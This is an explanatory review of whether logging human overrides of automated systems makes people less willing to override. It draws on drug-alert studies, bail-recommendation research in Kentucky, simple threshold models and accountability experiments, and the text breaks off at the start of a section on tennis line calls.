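# Does recording human overrides of automated systems make people less willing to override?

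## What counts as an override, a justified override and an override record

Automated systems that advise people or act for them usually let someone override them. A doctor can prescribe a drug despite a software warning, and a driver can take the wheel from a car that is steering itself. Many organisations record these overrides. Some also ask for a reason, check the record, or hold it against the person who overrode the system. These people are often the last check on a machine's errors, so it matters whether recording makes them less willing to override, including in cases where they should.

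Drug-interaction alerts show how an override leaves such a trace. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied three years of these alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Suppose a doctor there orders the cholesterol drug simvastatin for a patient who already takes amlodipine for blood pressure. The clinical decision support (software that gives health workers alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient) warns that the two drugs interact. The doctor can cancel the order, or override the alert by picking a reason from a short menu, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination". The file the researchers later downloaded included the names of both drugs, the date, the practice, the stated reason, and the prescriber's name, identification number, age, sex and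 experience.

Someone could later use that entry to check whether the doctor followed through. Slight and colleagues ranked prescribers by how often they overrode, took the 62 with the highest rates and drew eight overrides from each. They then checked the patients' charts to see whether the doctors had done what they said they would. Of 121 otherwise acceptable overrides where the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, only 43 led to the monitoring. Slight and colleagues did this for research, but an employer with the same file could run the same query, and so could a lawyer who obtained it. A doctor filling in the entry can't know who will eventually look at it.

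### Three ways to go against a machine

An override is a decision or action by a person that goes against what an automated system recommended or was doing. The term covers different kinds of acts, and the EU's AI Act separates some of them. Its rule on human oversight, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, puts the power to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a high-risk system in one clause and the power to halt the system with a stop button in another.

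When someone rejects advice, as in the doctor's case, nothing has happened yet and there is usually some time to think. The recommendation also stays on file, so a reviewer can compare it with what the person chose. Someone stopping a machine that is already acting may have only seconds, and stopping it destroys some of the evidence, because nobody can see whether the machine's next move would have been fine. In driving, engineers use the term disengagement for the moment when an automated system stops driving and a human takes over. The system starts some disengagements itself, and those are not overrides. Correcting an output afterwards is slower still, and the output may already have done harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 oversight policies and found 12 that explicitly let the subject of an automated decision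 ask a human to review it.

Even when a system only gives advice, a log may not show who overrode what. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a 2022 study of medication alerts, could not rely on the software's own label because many physicians complied with an alert and then prescribed the same thing again. The researchers counted a response as an override if an identical prescription for the same patient followed within 48 hours. A simple tally of responses to the alert would have counted these cases as acceptances.

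### Judging an override by what the person knew

An override is justified if it was reasonable given what the person knew at the time, however it turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue against the "outcome-graded" alternative, which counts an override as good if the system proves to have been wrong. They ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two loan applications with identical details, for which a system gives identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, though no one could have told the two applications apart.

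Judging an override by its outcome can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by what the doctor knew at the time. Suppose a doctor overrides a drug interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs together for a year without trouble, and she orders a blood test to be safe. The patient has a bad reaction anyway. At the end of a long clinic, her colleague closes the same alert for another patient without reading it. His patient is fine because the alert was based on an out-of-date medication list. Her override was justified by what she knew and his was not, but a hospital that disciplined staff by outcome would punish her rather than him.

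"What the person knew" has to include what a reasonable person in the same position would have checked. Otherwise, people could justify overrides by avoiding information. The colleague therefore can't defend his decision just by saying that he knew of nothing against the prescription.

Fok and Weld's standard, "strategy-graded" reliance, is close to this definition but narrower. Under this standard, a person should accept advice when the system is more likely than they are to be right. That judgment can take account of the particular case. In their example, a camera's automatic exposure usually works but errs on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. The standard leaves out the stakes. Someone might sensibly stop a machine if they saw a one-in-ten chance of an error that would kill someone. The override threshold, which is how probable a person must think a system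 error is before overriding, depends on how much harm would come from overriding wrongly and from accepting an error.

Reviewers can judge whether an override was justified without waiting for its outcome. In Slight and colleagues' study, an expert panel assessed overrides by the severity of the drug interaction and the clinical evidence for it, whether or not a patient came to harm, and found 68.2% of them appropriate. The sample came only from the doctors who overrode most often, so the share may be quite different among other doctors.

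### Four outcomes, and automation bias

In most studies, researchers can tell whether the system was right and whether the person went along with it, but not what the person knew. Those two observations give four possible outcomes.

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Correct acceptance | Missed override |
| The person overrides | Mistaken override | Justified override |

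The label in the last cell is only approximate. The careless doctor's override counts there because the alert was wrong, though he was right only by luck. The careful doctor acted reasonably, but her override is classed as a "mistaken override". Over many cases, the cell is still a usable proxy for justified overrides, since people who catch errors mostly have some reason for overriding, but it is a poor basis for judging a person on a single case.

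Separating the cells matters because people can follow a system more closely without getting better at telling its good advice from its bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessments based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. When those two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more often, although agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

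Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking other evidence, is a well-documented source of missed overrides. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe from prepared lists of drugs. Each list contained one dangerous drug, and the students could consult a reference work. They left out a particular safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios with no alerts, and in 64.3% when the software raised a false alarm about it. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, they prescribed it in 77.8% of scenarios, compared with 49.1% without software. Override logs don't capture this last kind of error, because there was no alert to accept or dismiss.

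The false-alarm figure probably combines automation bias with the effect of an extra step, since students had to give a reason to keep the drug but not to remove it. Other experiments have found the bias in different settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with 44 physicians, planting errors in half of a chatbot's case recommendations lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using such tools critically.

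A radiologist with automation bias does not notice that a suggestion is wrong, or does not check, while a deterred radiologist suspects an error but accepts the suggestion anyway. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the second case, in which an operator does not override for fear of the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right. A log records both cases as acceptances.

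### What can happen to the person afterwards

An override record is any stored evidence that a person overrode the system, from a line in a database to a signed explanation. Its format matters less for deterrence than the consequences it can have for the person who made the override.

A silent log saves the override and triggers no follow-up, though an engineer may use it to find alerts that misfire. Staff who don't know about the log cannot fear it, but those who do may wonder who else has access.

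A required reason means that an override goes through only after the person has stated why. This takes a few seconds and a little thought when overriding, though people can often avoid the thought. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. In 37.7% of them the prescriber selected no reason, so evidently not everyone was required to choose one from the menu. Typed explanations were rare, and 68% of them were nonsense such as "CCCC".

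Review by a superior creates accountability, the expectation of having to answer to someone for a decision, with possible consequences. The pressure can start above the reviewer. The EDPS reports that Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors.

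Employers need only a count of overrides to set adherence targets or discipline staff. An adherence target is an employer's goal for how closely staff decisions must match the system's output, and any organisation that logs overrides can calculate the adherence rate. A high rate can also raise the concern that staff override too rarely. When an external audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases, the EDPS asked whether the officers were still exercising their own judgement.

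Finally, an override can be used as evidence in court. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports on the 2022 trial of RaDonda Vaught, a Tennessee nurse who gave a patient a fatal dose of the wrong drug. According to case documents, she searched a computerised medication cabinet, triggered an override that unlocked many more drugs, and searched again. Prosecutors treated the override as a foundation of the reckless homicide charge. Vaught had told the nursing board that staff used overrides "as part of our practice every day". The court convicted her of gross neglect and negligent homicide.

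Her case also shows that an entry can move from one category to another. If overrides were as routine as she described, no one would have paid attention to hers had the patient lived. Someone deciding whether to override has to guess how far up this scale the entry might move, and may guess too high or too low.

Many systems record overrides in more detail than acceptances. In the Harvard practices, doctors had to give a reason for overriding an alert but not for cancelling the order. Lyell and colleagues built the same imbalance into their simulated software. Research can have this imbalance too. Slight and colleagues downloaded the 14,966 overridden alerts and left aside the roughly 9,900 that doctors had accepted, though some of those acceptances may have deprived a patient of a needed drug. A reviewer who starts from the override file will find mistaken overrides but not the cases where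 a doctor accepted an alert that should have been overridden.

### Why a falling override rate settles nothing by itself

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and overriding a wrong one always corrects it. The employer then begins to record overrides. The numbers here are invented.

| | Without a record | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that people override | 40 | 30 |
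| Right recommendations that people override (mistaken overrides) | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that people accept (missed overrides) | 10 | 20 |
| Total overrides | 100 | 50 |
| Total errors | 70 | 40 |
| Total cost, if a missed override costs ten times a mistaken one | 160 | 220 |

Missed overrides double from 10 to 20, while overrides halve and total errors fall from 70 to 40. If a missed override does ten times as much harm as a mistaken one, total harm rises from 160 (10 × 10 + 60) before the record to 220 (20 × 10 + 20) afterwards. Judged by the override file alone, decisions would still seem to have improved, because the share of overrides that were right rises from 40% to 60%.

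The same halving of overrides would have lowered the cost to 110 if people had kept all 40 of their correct overrides and dropped 50 of the mistaken ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point with a system that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. They are right every time if they override only its errors, but only one time in three if they override only its correct answers, even though they follow the system equally often in both cases.

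The overrides that recording discourages would not necessarily have been valuable. Green reviews evidence that people, including experts, tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. For example, American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which has raised detention rates. Recording might do some good if it discouraged overrides like these.

In the example, the record adds 10 missed overrides and removes 40 mistaken ones, so it does net harm only if a missed override is more than four times as harmful as a mistaken one. That is easy to believe of a self-driving test car heading for a pedestrian, where a needless takeover does almost no harm. With drug alerts, a mistaken override may well be the more harmful error, because it can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, whereas a missed one can mean that the patient gets a second-choice drug.

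## Why a record might deter: the argument and a simple model

The example above assumed that recording cuts the number of overrides. The argument that it does so in practice has four premises:

1. People know that the record exists.
2. They expect a wrong override to cost them more than a wrong acceptance.
3. That expectation raises their override threshold, so they need to be surer of an error before they act.
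4. Some of the overrides they give up were justified.

If all four premises hold, the record causes missed overrides. Each premise faces a serious objection, but the objections are easier to weigh with a numerical override threshold.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a nurse thinks the system is wrong with probability p. Let A be the harm she personally suffers if she accepts a wrong output, and B the harm she suffers if she overrides a right one. Harm can include anything she would mind, from a lawsuit to a guilty conscience. Let k be the fixed burden of making the record, such as the time spent typing a reason. She bears k on every override, including the correct ones.

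If she accepts, her expected cost is pA. If she overrides, it is (1 − p)B + k. She overrides when pA is greater than (1 − p)B + k, which rearranges to:

p > (B + k) / (A + B)

The right-hand side is her override threshold. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | A | B | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record, and both mistakes cost the same | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
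| She has to make a record when she overrides | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| The record also doubles the cost of a wrong override | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.70 |
| In addition, the machine shares the blame for a wrong acceptance | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.84 |
| The employer records acceptances too, so both mistakes cost 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.53 |

In this example, the paperwork matters much less than the blame. Halving A also has a large effect, and this can happen without anyone punishing overrides more harshly, as long as people accept "the computer recommended it" as an excuse.

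When the employer records acceptances as closely as overrides, most of the deterrent goes away, even though both mistakes are now twice as bad for the nurse as they were at the start. If the nurse also had to fill in the same form to accept, k would appear on both sides and cancel, and the threshold would return to exactly 0.50. In this model, the deterrent comes from the imbalance between the two records.

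The form can still matter a great deal when the person has little else at stake. If k is larger than A, the threshold rises above 1, and she accepts the output even when she is certain it is wrong. A hurried prescriber might do this when following a mistaken alert gives the patient a slightly worse drug and has no consequences for the prescriber.

A and B are also averages over what might happen. If B is 20, that could mean a reprimand worth 20 after every wrong override, or a dismissal worth 2,000 after one in a hundred. Staff rarely know those odds, so two people with the same employer and the same log may have quite different thresholds.

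### Objections to the four premises

Many people don't know about the record, and others heard about it in training but no longer think of it. This limits the argument more than it refutes it. Requiring people to give a reason for an override makes the record hard to overlook, and one well-publicised court trial can alert a whole profession to logs it had ignored for years. In that case the deterrent effect begins long after the logging did, and a study comparing the months before and after a hospital switched on its log would miss it.

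The premise that people are penalized for recorded overrides is more doubtful, because blame tends to follow visible harm, whether or not the person overrode anything. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. A judge who needlessly jails a defendant may escape scrutiny, since nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released. Cautious overrides may therefore bring very little penalty, even when recorded. The premise is more plausible for risky overrides, such as releasing someone whom the software would jail.

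A record can also protect the person who made it. A doctor who noted at the time that the patient had taken both drugs safely for a year is in a better position after a bad reaction than one who left no explanation, so writing the reason lowers B for her.

A system may also protect people from blame without exposing them to much of a penalty when they override it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, who invoked risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. The judges faced pressures that included heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who can cite the score only when it helps has a lower A, but not obviously a higher B.

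The argument can still hold without the full premise. A record raises the threshold whenever it raises B relative to A, or adds a k. If a wrong acceptance used to be five times as bad as a wrong override and is now only twice as bad, people should override less, even though a wrong acceptance is still the worse mistake.

People also might not weigh the penalties to themselves this way. A doctor presumably cares more about the patient than about the log. Suppose she would feel guilt worth 100 over either mistake. In the case where the penalty is 20 for a wrong override and 10 for a wrong acceptance, adding that guilt to both lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.53. Guilt therefore mostly cancels the deterrent if it is large relative to the penalty, but it probably matters less when the harm is slight or hard to trace to one decision. Expecting to have to explain herself might also make the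 doctor check more carefully, which would change p but not the threshold.

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 eliminates only borderline overrides, made by people who are between 50% and 70% sure, but these can be good ones. If a missed override and a mistaken one do equal harm, and people judge the probabilities well, every override in that range is more likely to be right than wrong. If a missed override does ten times as much harm as a mistaken one, overriding is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 11, and a person with a threshold of 0.70 passes up many justified overrides. Giving up borderline overrides may be no loss where people are overconfident and see errors that aren't there, so the harm from a higher threshold will differ from one field to another.

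### When a mistake against the recommendation costs more

McLaughlin and Spiess build a fuller model on a similar idea, which they call recommendation-dependent preferences. A recommendation usually changes a decision by giving the person information about the case. In their model, it also makes a mistake hurt more if the person went against the recommendation.

One of their examples is a bail judge. Jailing a defendant who would have behaved well has a cost, c₁, and releasing one who goes on to offend or miss court has a cost, c₂. The judge and the designer of the software agree on both. The judge alone pays an extra penalty, Δ, if she releases someone against a recommendation to jail and it goes badly. She therefore overrides that recommendation only when she puts the probability of misconduct at or below:

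c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

This is the threshold derived above, with c₁ for A and c₂ + Δ for B. If c₁, c₂ and Δ are all 10, she releases only defendants whose risk is at most one in three, so she has to think the recommendation is at least 67% likely to be wrong. Without the penalty Δ, 50% would be enough. An extension of the model adds a fixed cost for any override, right or wrong, which corresponds to k.

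Their simplest example shows how the penalty can discourage correct overrides. The judge and the software each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends if the two add up to 1 or more. The software recommends jail when its own number is above one half. Set each of the three costs at 10 again and take 1,000 recommendations to jail, of which 250 on average will be wrong. A judge who faces no penalty overrides 250 of the 1,000 and is right about 188 times. With the penalty, she overrides 167 and is right about 139 times. She makes 49 fewer correct overrides and 35 fewer mistaken ones. As in the earlier example, the share of her overrides that are right still rises, here from 75% to 83%.

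They prove a general version of this. As the penalty grows, the person follows the recommendation at least as often as before, and decisions get no better and usually worse from the designer's standpoint, because what the person privately knows about the case goes unused. The loss can be so large that giving no recommendation would have been better. It is greatest in hard cases, since someone who is certain of the right answer has no reason to fear a penalty that applies only to mistakes.

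The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the judge and the designer agree about how bad each mistake is before the penalty is added. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the judge and the designer disagree, pushing the judge towards the recommendation may improve decisions. An employer might well start recording overrides because he thinks staff override too readily, and in that case the theorem doesn't show that he is wrong.

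The penalty in the model can also come from different sources. McLaughlin and Spiess name institutional motives, including the wish to avoid audits and the fear of a public backlash or a lawsuit. They also offer a psychological motive that doesn't depend on an institution. In prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, a loss relative to some reference point weighs more than an equal gain. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses weigh twice as much as gains, the judge in the example has the same 67% threshold even when nobody is keeping a record. So the fact that staff follow a system closely doesn't show that they are afraid of the log.

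The proposed remedy is to withhold some recommendations, mainly where the algorithm is least certain. Without a recommendation there is nothing to override, so the penalty disappears and people use their own information freely. If the software otherwise recommends only "jail" or "release", people can also infer from a missing recommendation that the case is a middling one. If the software normally gives a full risk score, hiding the score removes information, which can only worsen the decisions of someone who feels no penalty. Hiding it can still help on balance if the penalty was distorting decisions badly enough.

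*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an experiment on withholding some of an algorithm's recommendations. Each of 1,083 people recruited online decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Both were relevant to whether the applicant was good. Participants made the correct decision 69.5% of the time without an algorithm and 76.2% of the time with recommendations from the algorithm that would have done best on its own. With a version that gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types, they were correct 78.8% of the time.

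The best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation and was tuned to the applicants about whom participants were likely to be unsure. Withholding recommendations also beat the ordinary design. The experiment has no bearing on the fear of audits, because participants could earn the same bonus for a correct decision whether or not they followed the algorithm.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

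*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a bail reform in Kentucky to study real decisions. Within 24 hours of a defendant being booked into jail, a court officer would describe the case to a judge over the phone. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to be released. The officer could also mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), which was based on a 12-question checklist.

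In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money from defendants at low or moderate risk, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Officers calculated the risk levels as before. Judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright compares two theories of how recommendations affect judges. If a recommendation only provides information, the new law should have changed nothing, because judges already had access to the risk level and the recommendation followed automatically from it. If it also changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could now say she had followed the legislature's recommendation if a defendant she released committed a crime.

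Judges had reason to want that cover. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a bail mistake is visible only when the judge was lenient and something went wrong. Kentucky's trial judges also have to win elections to keep their posts (American Constitution Society, 2018). Albright told McKay in an interview that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

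Her data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She excluded offences for which the same law told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because the mix of those cases could have changed. She first compared cases that gained a recommendation with high-risk cases, which did not. This method, called differences-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points at low and moderate risk, from a base of 31%. The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the reform, although the data include less than three months of that period.

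She then compared defendants on either side of the border between moderate and high risk. The checklist gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24, and the recommendation applied up to a score of 13. Judges heard only the risk level, so they couldn't tell how near a defendant was to the border. After the reform, defendants just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Part of that gap arose because defendants above the border were labeled "high" risk and more often had a felony conviction. But both differences also existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one (a method called differences-in-discontinuities) leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Among defendants with a score of 14, 16% got lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

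The law had also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so the level itself may have been new information for some of them. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the levels by looking at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The results implied that they had done so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30 to 40% in lenient bail for these marginal cases. She also checked people arrested for misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Any judge could see without a label that they were low risk, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 points for them too.

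This is good evidence that a recommendation can change experienced professionals' decisions without giving them new information. It is much weaker evidence about records, because Albright isolates the effect of adding a recommendation, and her data don't vary in whether anyone recorded an override or could look it up later. The duty to give a reason began at the same time as the recommendation, so the estimate may include a small k, but there is no way to separate it out.

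The reform also affected A more than B. In Kentucky a wrong acceptance meant releasing someone who then offended, and the law plausibly made that mistake less damaging for the judge. A wrong override meant demanding money from someone who would have behaved, a mistake that hardly anyone could detect if the person stayed in jail. With B that low, the formula predicts that judges would keep overriding freely, and even after the reform they required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

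Albright has only anecdotal evidence for a rise in B. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had gone against the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about ignoring software that rates a child as high risk, replied, "and you're just going to let them go?"

Liability is an inference in the Kentucky study too, because Albright did not measure what judges feared. Even with new information ruled out, liability is not the only possible explanation. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, since it came from an elected legislature, and others may have treated it as the default. In the abstract now on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright no longer mentions liability and says that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost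 of certain decisions".

An earlier study of the same reform casts some doubt on the liability explanation. In 2018, law professor Megan Stevenson examined the effects of the whole package of mandatory risk levels and recommendations. Releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, but more than half of that gain had vanished by the beginning of 2016, The Intercept (2020) reports. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways". Having to give a brief explanation over the phone evidently didn't stop them. Albright's data end in June 2013, just before Kentucky replaced the checklist with a different tool, so they can't be used to explain the reversal. If the recommendation still protected judges from blame in 2016, they were making less use of that protection. Perhaps they had found that the public blamed them anyway, or perhaps the recommendation had worked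 mainly while it was new.

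## What experiments on accountability found

Recording overrides could make people check more carefully, even if it also makes them warier of overriding. A nurse who expects to answer for her decisions has a reason to open the patient's chart before she accepts the software's dose, and the chart may show whether that dose is wrong. This is the main argument against the view that recording prevents good overrides, because people who check more carefully might make better decisions about when to override.

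### Noticing an error and acting on the suspicion

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a definition of good reliance that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference. Accountability can affect either step, and it can improve one while worsening the other.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a doctor has 100 cases in which she is 60% sure that the software is wrong, and she judges those odds accurately. Without a record, she overrides the software when she is at least 50% sure that it is wrong. With a record, she must be at least 70% sure. In the last row of the table, the record also prompts her to read each patient's chart, which leaves her either 95% or 5% sure that the software is wrong.

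| | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Missed overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Record, no extra checking | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Record, and she reads the chart | 58 | 3 | 2 |

With the record alone, she lets all 60 errors stand. If she also reads the chart, she catches 58 and makes only three mistaken overrides, because the evidence usually puts her well above or below the threshold for overriding. A higher threshold therefore does most of its harm when people can't resolve their doubts or don't try to.

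To tell whether people have become less willing to override or better at spotting errors, researchers have to count overrides of wrong advice and of right advice separately. If both become rarer together, people have become less willing to override without getting better at spotting errors. Mishra and colleagues found this pattern in their used-car experiment. Participants with one version of the interface overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice, while those with another version overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice and 22.6% of the right advice.

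### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Much of the evidence that accountability improves checking comes from simulated flight. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues divide the errors people make with automation into two kinds. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

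People who are not held accountable often follow an automated aid's wrong instructions and miss events it doesn't flag. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond to an event. The aid failed to flag six events, and the students who had it missed 2.4 of these on average, against 0.2 for those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

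In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability with students in a flight simulation. Before the task, they made some participants responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. According to *Check the box!* (2023), which reports a later experiment on recruitment software, these participants verified the system's recommendations more and made better decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, lists the experiment among those in which accountability reduced errors of both omission and commission.

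The drop in omission errors is more informative than the drop in commission errors. A student can make fewer commission errors simply by rejecting more of the aid's instructions, good and bad alike. To avoid omission errors she has to watch the gauges, because there is no instruction to reject. So accountability seems to have improved people's ability to notice errors, and not only their willingness to override the machine. However, the students had to answer for wrong acceptances as well as wrong overrides, so an employer who wanted the same benefit would probably have to review both.

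The same group had less success with professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on pilots of highly computerised aircraft who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had found a similar link between perceived accountability and resistance to automation bias in a simulated cockpit.

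Perhaps airline pilots already expect to answer for everything they do in a cockpit, so an experimenter can do little to make them feel more accountable. Or perhaps careful pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, and the feeling itself has no effect. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers looked for the pattern afterward and didn't assign the feeling at random. Either way, an employer who starts keeping a record can't count on it to make people feel the accountability that went with better checking.

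### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

*Check the box!* reported a similar null result with a different task. Ninety-three people, most of them psychology students, played recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for a job, and participants had to choose five. The researchers planted three errors in each of two rounds. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by clicking through to the applicants' details.

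One group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning. They felt more responsible than the control group, averaging 3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale, but the instructions had no clear effect on what they did. In the first round they opened an average of 10.5 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group, a gap that could easily be chance. A third group, warned that such systems make errors, opened an average of 15.2. People who looked at more of the details tended to choose better applicants, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose.

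The task may have been too easy to reveal much, since every group picked more than four of the best five applicants on average. With about 30 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect. They suggest that participants in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt accountable too. They also suggest that responsibility helps when people are held responsible for how they decide, not for how the decision turns out. That explanation fits less well, because the instructions told people to expect questions about their reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the warning about errors gave people a reason to think checking was worth the effort, while the statement about responsibility only told them it was their job.

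### When accountability improves thought and when it produces conformity

Psychologists had found equally mixed effects of accountability long before they studied it in automation. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when having to answer to others reduces a bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. Philip Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The form that does, he said, starts before the decision and makes people answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

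Agreeing with the audience is the easiest way to prepare for scrutiny, but people who don't know the audience's views have to anticipate objections from every side. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting of experienced advertising agency staff and found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate.

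Staff usually have some idea what their managers think of a system the organisation has paid for. If a hospital's managers have praised the software, a doctor knows that accepting its advice is the safe choice. If the hospital also records overrides but not acceptances, she can reasonably guess that it considers overrides suspect. She would find it much harder to please a reviewer by conforming if the reviewer sampled both and had not said what override rate was right.

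The effect of accountability also depends on what the reviewer judges. Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability they answer for how it turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that process accountability worked better in most experiments. It has led people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities more accurately, and put less additional money into failing investments. One proposed reason is that people feel safe as long as they use a defensible procedure, whereas the prospect of a bad outcome makes them anxious and rigid.

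The doctor who overrode an alert because her patient had taken both drugs safely for a year could prepare for a process review by checking the patient's history and arranging a blood test. The result of an outcome review would depend partly on luck, so the safest choice for her may be to let the software decide.

But Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results carry over to ordinary workplaces. In most of the experiments, people did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think hard about what they could defend. Employers often have an approved procedure. If it amounts to "follow the software unless one of these exceptions applies", then judging staff by process will mostly encourage them to follow the software, even when it is wrong for a reason the exceptions don't cover.

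Outcome accountability has also encouraged people to override. In a 1986 experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a formula the experimenters gave them, and looked for something better. An employer should want this if the formula is poor, but it leads to mistaken overrides if the formula is better than most people's judgement.

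Timing is the easiest condition for an override record to meet. A doctor who knows that the hospital logs overrides can take this into account when checking her next decision. But when a surprise audit examines last year's log, staff can no longer change the decisions they made. Tetlock told Beck that people in this position put most of their effort into explaining why they were right, which makes them more rigid. Staff who have just defended accepting past recommendations may well find it harder to notice the next bad one.

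Small differences in tone may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to explain a conclusion with telling them that they "will be required" to explain it. They suggest that part of the apparent advantage of process accountability may come from the respect shown by interviewing people about their reasoning. Requiring a nurse to justify an override on a form would show less respect.

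### Tennis umpires and public correction

Tennis provides evidence from real work, with a precise measure of who was right from Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where each ball landed. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call. If Hawk-Eye's result differed from the umpires' call, the stadium screen showed it and the call changed. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, worked out the umpires' original calls in 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them played without the challenge system.

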